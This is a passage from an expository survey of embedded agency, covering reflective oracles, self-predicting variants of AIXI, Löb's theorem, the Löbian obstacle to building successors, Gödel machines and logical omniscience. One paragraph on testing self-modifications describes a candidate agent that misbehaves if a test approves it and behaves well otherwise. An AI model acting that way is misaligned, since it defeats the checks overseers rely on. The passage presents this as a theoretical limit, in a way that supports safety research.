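Like the player with the card, an agent might be able to give correct probabilities for its own actions even when any definite prediction would be wrong. AIXI can't do this for an agent like itself, because none of the worlds it considers contains such an agent.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, a mismatch that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its hypotheses can include worlds with programs that roughly imitate it, but not a world that contains AIXI itself, so the usual guarantee that its forecasts will become accurate doesn't apply in such a world.

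Replacing AIXI with a computable predictor wouldn't solve the problem. Like Lattimore and Hutter's world that withholds every reward, a computable world can run the predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. So no computable predictor can learn every computable world.

Richer hypotheses don't help either. In computation theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether any given program halts. If every hypothesis can consult a halting oracle, the best predictor for those hypotheses needs something stronger. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap appears with any deterministic oracle.

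### An oracle for questions about itself

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, close this gap with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The machines in their theory are programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. A question to the oracle names a machine and a number p, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

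- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

For example, if a machine rolls a die and outputs 1 only when it rolls a six, the oracle answers "yes" for p = 0.1 and "no" for p = 0.2. The difficult questions are about machines that consult the same oracle. Such a machine can even query it about itself, because the recursion theorem lets a machine use its own code.

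Suppose a machine, like the contrary agent, asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random. No other behaviour of the oracle is consistent with the rules. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer "yes" 70% of the time, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

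This works only because the machine never sees the exact probability. If it did, it might output 1 whenever that probability was one half or less and 0 otherwise, so no probability would be correct. Yes-or-no answers only let it narrow the range. It asks about one half, then about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. After ten questions, the range is about a thousandth wide. An agent with such an oracle can therefore learn the probabilities of its own actions as precisely as it likes, but not always exactly.

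Some machines run for ever without any output. The oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 and 1 in any proportion, so it doesn't solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. The oracle must answer "yes" for p = 1/2 if the program halts, but it may also answer "yes" if the program never halts.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

One oracle can satisfy the rules for every machine at once. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, whose role is easiest to see by considering the contrary machine alone.

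Let x be the chance that the oracle answers "yes" about this machine. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below one half, the machine probably outputs 1, so the rules require the oracle to always answer "yes", and x should be 1. If x is above one half, it should be 0. If we plot the values the rules allow against the actual value of x on a square, the graph runs along the top as far as the middle, then drops to the bottom.

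A consistent oracle corresponds to a point on the graph where the acceptable value equals the actual one. Such points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At exactly one half, every value of x is acceptable, so a vertical line joins the two parts of the graph and crosses the diagonal. Without this line, the graph would jump from top to bottom and miss the diagonal.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many quantities at once. It applies when each point of a suitable region has a set of acceptable replies, each set has no gaps, and the sets change from point to point without leaving a break in the graph. Some point must then be among its own acceptable replies. Fallenstein and her co-authors used a version for infinitely many dimensions, in which each point is a table listing the chance of a "yes" to every question and the chance that each machine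 outputs 1. The theorem guarantees that some table satisfies all the rules, but gives no method for finding it.

There may also be many such tables. Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can consistently always answer "yes", always answer "no", or toss a fair coin. The machine's beliefs about itself will be correct in all three cases, but its behaviour depends on which oracle it has.

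### An agent among its own hypotheses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to define an agent that belongs to its own hypothesis class. The problem comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to what the others are actually doing. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

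A small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then always defect. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the set of such strategies contains its own best replies. The set loses this property if we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move.

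Leike and his co-authors solve this problem by taking as hypotheses all the worlds that machines with a given reflective oracle can produce, including every computable world. Such a machine can also produce a Bayesian mixture of these worlds. An agent that acts optimally according to this mixture is also such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it or several agents like it.

The agent can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Fallenstein and her co-authors use a world in which action 0 earns 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15. If 20 dollars is worth 1 and 15 dollars is worth 0.75, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with this probability:

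(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, gets the answer "no", and takes action 0. When the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random.

Two such agents might play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If either agent favoured one side, the other would exploit this, so the only consistent outcome is that both choose at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Neither agent needs a special theory of opponents, because each treats the other as an ordinary part of the world.

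But a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to play well. Leike and his co-authors give an example using the dogmatic priors described earlier, which make an agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from its chosen policy. One player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and could win every round by always playing heads, but its prior makes switching seem too dangerous.

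Players who explore by Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Over time, it becomes almost certain that each player's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply to the others. The players don't need to know the game, or even that there are other players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to players with any finite number of actions. It also reports that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where Bayesian players know the game and play it repeatedly, and it proves that these players also approach a Nash equilibrium.

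### Predicting oneself instead of planning

The agents discussed so far plan by searching through their possible futures, as AIXI does. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) describe Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this search with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then uses that choice as evidence about its own policy.

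By definition, this choice is at least as good as what the agent expected of itself. As the agent updates its expectations to match, its later estimates assume better behaviour, which can lead to better choices. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. They also compared small, computable versions of both agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

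Self-AIXI is an example of an agent that has to learn about its own policy even though that policy is fixed. Its definition determines what it will do after every history, except when there are ties, but it learns how it tends to act by observing its own actions.

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't get stuck with a false belief about itself. Suppose Self-AIXI can pay 1 token to start a job, and can then either finish it and receive 5 tokens or abandon it and receive nothing. It gives itself only a 10% chance of finishing, so it expects to lose half a token by starting, and it declines. If it did start, it would certainly finish, because 5 tokens are better than none. But by declining, it never finds this out, so it will decline every later offer too. AIXI would plan both steps together and gain 4 tokens.

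Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call being "sensible off-policy", and conjecture that Self-AIXI normally meets it. Wyeth and his co-authors call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any particular set of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes the need for it by having the agent sometimes act at random. The agent with the job would then start it by accident, finish it, and learn that it finishes what it starts. The agent loses some reward by acting at random, so this version only comes within a small margin of the optimum.

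Catt and colleagues also assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the policies it considered, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a set using a reflective oracle.

### One distribution for actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct way to put AIXI inside its world, without an oracle. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its observations. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses a single mixture of programs to predict both, as if the same laws produced them. Since its actions come from a process that none of these programs can match, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

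Joint AIXI can then fail in a very simple world that echoes each action back as the next observation. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about the universal mixture of programs. They constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, and used the mixture's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits so that the mixture never becomes reliably confident about the copies. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the echoing world is one of its hypotheses and predicts every observation perfectly, whatever the actions are.

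The failure comes from missing probability. Some programs print a few bits and then run for ever without printing another, so the mixture's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. Suppose it gives 0.60 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 missing. Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.61, normalises them and gives the correct bit over 98%. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the normalised mixture does learn to predict the copied bits. Wyeth and Hutter use this to show that normalised joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions.

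The negative result may not matter in practice, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the ones that mislead it. The positive result is also limited, because nobody has proved that normalisation is enough when the environment involves chance.

Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn the random patterns too, using the predictor's ability to include itself in its hypotheses. The rule "each even bit copies the one before" is an incomplete hypothesis because it doesn't predict the odd bits. Kusum completes it by using the predictor's own forecasts for those bits. With a reflective oracle, this hybrid is among the predictor's hypotheses, so the hybrid's total advantage over the predictor can't exceed a fixed limit. The two make identical forecasts for the odd bits, so any advantage must come from the even ones.

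The limit depends on the length of the shortest program for the rule, plus a constant. If these add up to 100 bits, then on average fewer than 3,500 of the predictor's forecasts will differ from the rule by more than 0.1, even over an endless sequence. The same proof works for rules that give probabilities, such as "each even bit copies the one before with probability 0.9".

### One's own choice as evidence

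*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Since the agents predict their own actions as part of a universe, those actions can be evidence about the rest of that universe.

This matters most when other agents are similar. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each gets 3 tokens if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let s be the probability an agent gives to the other making the same choice as itself, whichever choice that is. Then:

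expected tokens from cooperating = 3s

expected tokens from defecting = s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperating is better by this calculation if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent's identical copy would make the same choice as the agent, so the agent should cooperate with it.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against a copy, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does. The *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* framework adopts the evidential view. Its prior also favours some similarity between agents, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

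When the true universe is among their hypotheses, these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs. Reflective oracles make it possible to meet this condition for a class of universes that includes all computable ones. But the policies can still be poor if the agents' beliefs are wrong. For example, an agent that always defects may never find out how its opponent would have responded to cooperation.

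### What the oracle costs

No physical agent has a reflective oracle, but Leike and his co-authors proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure lists every possible question. At stage k, it considers tables that answer the first k questions, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and rejects any table that already breaks the rules. It extends a surviving table to the next question, and goes back to try another table if no extension works. It can return to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles.

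The procedure is too slow to be practical. At stage ten, which covers just ten questions, there are already more than 10³⁰ possible tables. The procedure also doesn't show when an answer has settled, so an agent that relied on it would only ever have provisional beliefs about itself. But an optimal policy for an agent with this oracle is limit-computable, unlike AIXI's policy, and Wyeth and Hutter consider this a promising starting point for practical approximations.

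They see the theory's need for unlimited computation as its main weakness, partly because it leaves open how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. An agent that already draws every conclusion instantly has no use for a faster processor or a better way of thinking. The oracle gives the agent consistent beliefs about what it will do, but the theory doesn't describe an agent that is still working things out.

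Having several agents creates a further difficulty, because the theorems assume that they all use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. Both go left under one consistent oracle and right under another. If each driver consults a different one, they collide, even though each driver's beliefs are internally consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but think the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that is only predicting itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world.

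## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A reflective oracle gives an agent consistent beliefs about itself without the agent having to work them out, but a physical agent has to reach its conclusions step by step. Mathematical proof is the most reliable known way to do that. If such an agent could prove that its proofs never lead to false conclusions, it could rely on its later decisions without checking each one.

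### What Gödel and Tarski proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A program can check any proof in PA, and can list all of PA's theorems by going through every possible text and keeping the conclusions of the valid proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A consistent system can still be unsound, because it can prove false statements that don't contradict anything else it proves.

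Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems in 1931. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, states them for any "reasonable" system, meaning one that is consistent, contains a little arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list:

- First incompleteness theorem: the system leaves some statements in its own language neither proved nor disproved.
- Second incompleteness theorem: the system does not prove its own consistency.

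For sound systems, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. Arithmetic can express any statement of the form "this program halts on this input". If a sound system could prove or disprove every such statement, a program could solve the halting problem by searching the system's theorems for the answer in each case.

Gödel coded texts as numbers, so that statements about proofs became statements of arithmetic. He then used self-reference to construct a statement G that amounts to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, the proof could be checked by arithmetic within PA, so PA would also prove that G is provable. This contradicts G, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved "PA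 is consistent", it would prove G. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

Alfred Tarski showed that truth is even harder to define within arithmetic than provability. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states his theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. If one did, self-reference would produce a statement equivalent to "this statement is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

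An agent that reasons in PA therefore can't even write "everything PA proves is true" as a single statement of arithmetic. It can only write "if PA proves P, then P" for one statement P at a time. Logicians call these conditional statements reflection principles.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove a reflection principle, a statement of the form "if PA proves P, then P", only when it can prove P itself.

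Write □P for "PA proves P". The argument needs three facts, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If PA proves P, it also proves □P, because it can verify the proof.
- PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- PA proves that if □P, then □□P.

Now assume that PA proves □P → P. Self-reference gives a statement S that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "□S → P". In words, S amounts to "if PA proves this statement, then P". The following reasoning can take place inside PA:

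1. Suppose □S. Since S is equivalent to "□S → P", it follows that □(□S → P).
2. From □S it also follows that □□S.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □P.
4. By the assumption, □P → P, so P.
5. Steps 1 to 4 have proved "□S → P". This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
6. PA can verify that proof, so it proves □S. Combined with "□S → P", this gives P.

If P is the statement "0 = 1", the reflection principle amounts to "PA is consistent", and by Löb's theorem PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem therefore includes Gödel's second theorem as a special case. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the general theorem as showing that a proof system can prove its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove the statement.

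Löb's theorem can help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to DupocBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays a copy of itself, each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's, which seems to leave both choices undetermined. But if a short enough proof that they cooperate exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. This conditional statement is a reflection principle that can be proved, so by Löb's theorem the proof of cooperation exists. Both copies find it if the length limit is high enough.

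### Building a successor

The theorem creates a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to replace itself with a better version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares work through a simple case in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

Their agent has a default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must include a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent does at least as well as its default policy.

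Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse and its default is to leave the vents alone. It is considering installing a faster version of itself, with the same axioms, that will read the thermometer tomorrow and decide whether to move the vents. The agent would like to reason as its designers did: "My successor will either leave the vents alone or have a proof that moving them is at least as good. Either way, the result will be at least as good as leaving them alone."

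The last sentence relies on a reflection principle, because it goes from "my successor has a proof" to "what it proved is true". By Löb's theorem, the agent can justify this step for every action the successor might take only if it can already prove that each of those actions is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the default would then have to be the worst possible policy. In any ordinary greenhouse that is false, so the agent can't prove it and doesn't install the successor.

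The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out today what the successor should do at every possible temperature, but then it would already have done the successor's thinking. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor by reasoning about how it makes decisions, without predicting them.

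The obstacle applies only to proofs the agent hasn't seen. If the successor shows each proof to the old agent before acting, the old agent can check it and accept the conclusion. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act. This is safe, but it gives up much of the benefit of a successor that works independently.

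### The button that never gets pressed

Giving the agent an extra axiom that lets it trust later versions of itself would make its system inconsistent. Those versions have the same axiom, so the system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it must then be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show how this leads to bad decisions.

An agent wants somebody to press a button, but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation tomorrow. It reasons: "If I wait, then tomorrow I will either press the button or have found a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I can wait." The argument is equally convincing every day, so the agent waits for ever.

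They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids it because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The same obstacle stops the greenhouse agent from making a sensible upgrade, so any way of removing it has to avoid making the agent procrastinate. The paradox assumes that the agent is indifferent to delay. If each day of waiting slightly reduced its reward, pressing the button tomorrow would be worse than pressing it today, and this argument for waiting would fail.

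An agent can get some self-trust by working down a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC with axioms for trusting T₀, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, but after seven replacements the agent is back at T₀ and can't justify another. Each successor also has weaker axioms than the agent that built it, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound systems in which each one proves that the next is sound for a limited class of statements. These are claims that something holds at every moment, where a program can check each moment, such as "the AI never destroys the world". An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of replacements. But no endless sequence of sound systems can do this for all statements. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein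 and Stuart Armstrong that if every system in an endless chain extends PA and proves the next one sound, then each system has only nonstandard models, meaning that its theorems can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. In a nonstandard model, "the button gets pressed on some day" can be true because of a day that nobody could reach by counting.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a design for an agent that improves itself by proof. The agent is a computer whose initial program has one part that deals with the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the initial program itself. Including the program needn't be circular, since a program can contain a description of its own code, as a self-printing program does.

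The machine may rewrite any part of its program, including the proof searcher, but only after finding a proof of the following inequality, which he calls a target theorem:

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of carrying on with the present one

Some improvements are easy to justify. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to install, the machine can probably prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact value of making it or not making it.

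Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is "globally optimal" in a special sense. The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the present program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 100 tokens that would end all further rewriting. Its present program would find one worth 130 tomorrow. If waiting a day loses 5 tokens, keeping the present program is worth 125. The inequality is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with sound axioms won't prove it.

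The comparison is only with what the present program would go on to do, so the result may be far from the best program that could run on the hardware. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but it generally requires them to be sound. If PA is consistent, for example, so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", but that system proves something false.

A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. Better axioms might justify the change, or a proof might exist but be too long to find in the time available. So a machine that hasn't rewritten itself for a thousand years may have the best possible program, or it may be missing a great improvement that it can't justify. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems too pessimistic, because people often adopt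 improvements after testing them.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle stops a Gödel machine from making even some obvious improvements. The machine can't verify the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than keeping its present program. If its axioms were inconsistent, the present program could "prove" anything, and might by luck choose the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite would do better. This suggests that proofs of improvement may be rare, which is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem because the theorem only covers rewrites for which the machine has found a proof.

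Recent self-improving systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the coding agents in Wang, Piękos and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use benchmark tests instead of proofs to decide which changes to build on.

No automatic test can be perfect, though. For any program that must approve or reject the replacement of one agent by another, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the recursion theorem to construct candidates that the program misjudges. Like the contrary program in the proof of Rice's theorem, a candidate could misbehave if the test approves it and behave well otherwise. A cautious test can avoid approving bad candidates by rejecting everything it can't verify, but it will also reject some good ones.

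### Adding trust one step at a time

PA can't prove its own consistency, but anyone who accepts PA can add "PA is consistent" as a new axiom. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency either, so they can add that as another axiom, and so on. They can then combine the axioms from all the finite steps into one system and continue from there. Logicians number the stages with ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The combined system is stage ω, and adding the axiom that it is consistent gives stage ω + 1.

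This procedure looks very powerful. In 1939 Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test on each number, some version of stage ω + 1 proves the statement. Fermat's last theorem has this form.

The statement that infinitely many axioms are consistent has different versions, because it must refer to a program that lists the axioms, and different programs can produce the same list. A simplified form of the trick uses a program that lists the ordinary axioms of stage ω while searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. If it finds one, it adds "0 = 1" to the list. Because the theorem is true, the program never finds one, so it lists exactly the ordinary axioms. But "the axioms on this program's list are consistent" implies Fermat's last theorem, since a counterexample would have put a contradiction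 on the list. Anyone who adds this statement as an axiom can prove the theorem in a few lines.

However, one can't know that the program lists only the ordinary axioms without already knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true. Walsh quotes Turing as saying of his own result, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value".

Solomon Feferman obtained a stronger result in 1962 by adding reflection principles instead of consistency statements. Each stage adds axioms of the form "for every number n, if the previous system proves that n has property P, then n has property P". He proved that every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage along some path.

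Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof that shows why this doesn't help an agent discover new truths. A path must be a well-order, which means one can't keep stepping down it for ever. Otherwise each system on the path might depend on a lower one without end, as in the procrastination paradox. For any statement of arithmetic, they describe a path that is a well-order exactly if the statement is true. The system at the top of this path proves the statement whether or not it is true, so an agent that didn't check the path could prove falsehoods. But checking that the path is a well-order is as hard as finding out whether the statement is true.

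No program can tell in general which paths are well-orders. This problem is much harder than the halting problem and isn't even limit-computable. An agent could instead follow one fixed path that it has good reason to trust, proving more at each stage. But if a program can list all the axioms along that path, Gödel's theorems apply to the resulting system too.

### Knowing which machine one is

Some philosophers have thought that people can escape these limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces the idea to the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel statement that it can't prove, but Lucas argued that a person can see that this statement is true. He concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later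 defended a similar argument.

This doesn't follow, because Gödel's argument shows only that the statement is true if the machine is consistent. The machine can prove that conditional claim too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, which may be hopeless for a machine as complicated as a brain. If the person may rely on an informal conviction that it is consistent, there is no obvious reason a machine couldn't do the same.

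The philosopher Paul Benacerraf found another gap in Lucas's argument in 1967. Constructing a machine's Gödel statement requires its program, so the argument assumes that if I am a machine, I can find out which one. A machine might know that it is a machine without knowing its own program. Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (1968) that his argument was a method for refuting any specific machine proposed as a model of the mind. But the method works only on machines that Lucas can show to be consistent, so it could fail on the correct model if that machine were too complicated for him to check.

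Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, states that if an idealised version of me is a particular machine, then I can't prove with mathematical certainty that I am that machine, though I could have very good evidence for it. For example, an engineer might show me my circuit diagram and predict my answers correctly for years.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof of a more precise result, due to William Reinhardt. Here a machine "knows" the statements it eventually lists. If a machine knows basic logic and arithmetic and never lists anything false, it can know its own code or know that everything it knows is true, but not both.

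Suppose a machine knew both the code that lists everything it knows and that everything it knows is true. From the code, it could construct a statement D equivalent to "this code never lists D". It could then reason that if D were false, the code would list D, so the machine would know D, and D would be true. D therefore can't be false. The machine has now proved D, so the code lists D, which makes D false.

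Alexander also constructs a machine of each permitted kind. One knows its own code and lists only true statements, but doesn't know that they are all true. The other knows that everything it knows is true, but doesn't know its own code. An embedded agent that has read its own source code is in the first position, so it cannot prove its own reliability, however reliable it is. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds a related problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in economics and computer science, which become inconsistent once an agent can form statements about its own knowledge. The paper proposes weaker replacements.

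### Confidence without proof

None of these theorems prevents an agent from being very confident in its axioms. Soon after Gödel's work, Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using an assumption about ordinals that PA can't prove. His proof is a reason for confidence but not certainty, because one has to trust the new assumption. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions another reason. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many of its axioms, and ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite selection of them. But it can't combine these results into a proof that all the axioms are consistent together.

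The paper also considers estimators that weigh arguments and can revise their conclusions, instead of settling them permanently by proof. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these estimators, so they might be able to trust their own later conclusions. Logical inductors, for instance, assign probabilities to mathematical statements and learn to trust their own future probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that one early probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

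Demski and colleagues have begun to work out when an agent that maximises expected utility will trust its later choices, meaning that it sees no advantage in changing them now. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. If an agent picks its whole policy at once, like the player with the card, trust is easy to prove but not very interesting, because there are no later decisions to trust. So they also study an agent that picks each action only when it needs to, and prove that under certain assumptions it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

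Some of these assumptions are severe. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent's reward must depend only on what it does, regardless of how it decided. The agent must also estimate the value of its later best choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. If the agent may underestimate the value of its later choice by up to 0.3 tokens, a modification can look at most 0.3 tokens better than no modification. For the agent to trust itself fully in the long run, that error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

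Such an agent may lose nothing by lacking a proof. Suppose the greenhouse agent earns 10 tokens a day and is 99% sure that its successor would earn 12, with a 1% chance of earning nothing. The successor's expected earnings are 11.88 tokens a day, so an agent that maximises expected reward installs it. An agent that insists on proof keeps earning 10. It loses out because of its rule about when to act, since Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any agent from installing the successor.

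If a mistake would be catastrophic, a remaining 1% of doubt matters much more, and a proof could be very valuable. Agents can sometimes get one. For example, a program can prove that a policy for noughts and crosses never loses by checking every possible game, without first proving that arithmetic is consistent. In harder cases, the agent's axioms may not be enough to prove that the best available policy is the best. That policy earns the same reward either way, so an agent can be fully optimised without being able to prove that it is.

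## Is there always more to work out by thinking?

An agent that had observed everything it could might still have plenty to think about, including whether its own policy is the best one. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of thinking because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. As the first section explained, it is why a perfect Bayesian can't be unsure of any digit of pi.

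The assumption also distorts the picture of how people learn about the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Mercury. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that its orbit did not fit Newton's equations, but they lacked a theory that explained it until he thought of one. A perfect Bayesian starts with every hypothesis in mind, so it would have credited general relativity as soon as the measurements came in.

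No program can be logically omniscient, even about arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute a probability for every statement of arithmetic, obeying the laws of probability and giving every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) a probability of one. We could then build a list by going through the statements in order and adding either the statement or its negation, whichever was more probable together with everything already on the list. The joint probability of the statements on the list would stay above zero at every step, so the list would never contradict PA, and it would eventually answer every question in arithmetic. A program could therefore list a consistent set of axioms that leaves no statement of arithmetic undecided, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

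The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, a "Dutch book", that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too harsh for a reasoner who needs time to think. A bookie who has calculated that some distant digit of pi is even can sell a 50-cent ticket on "odd" to someone who hasn't, and the buyer is certain to lose only because they haven't done the calculation. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells both called for a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet.

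### A market in mathematical statements

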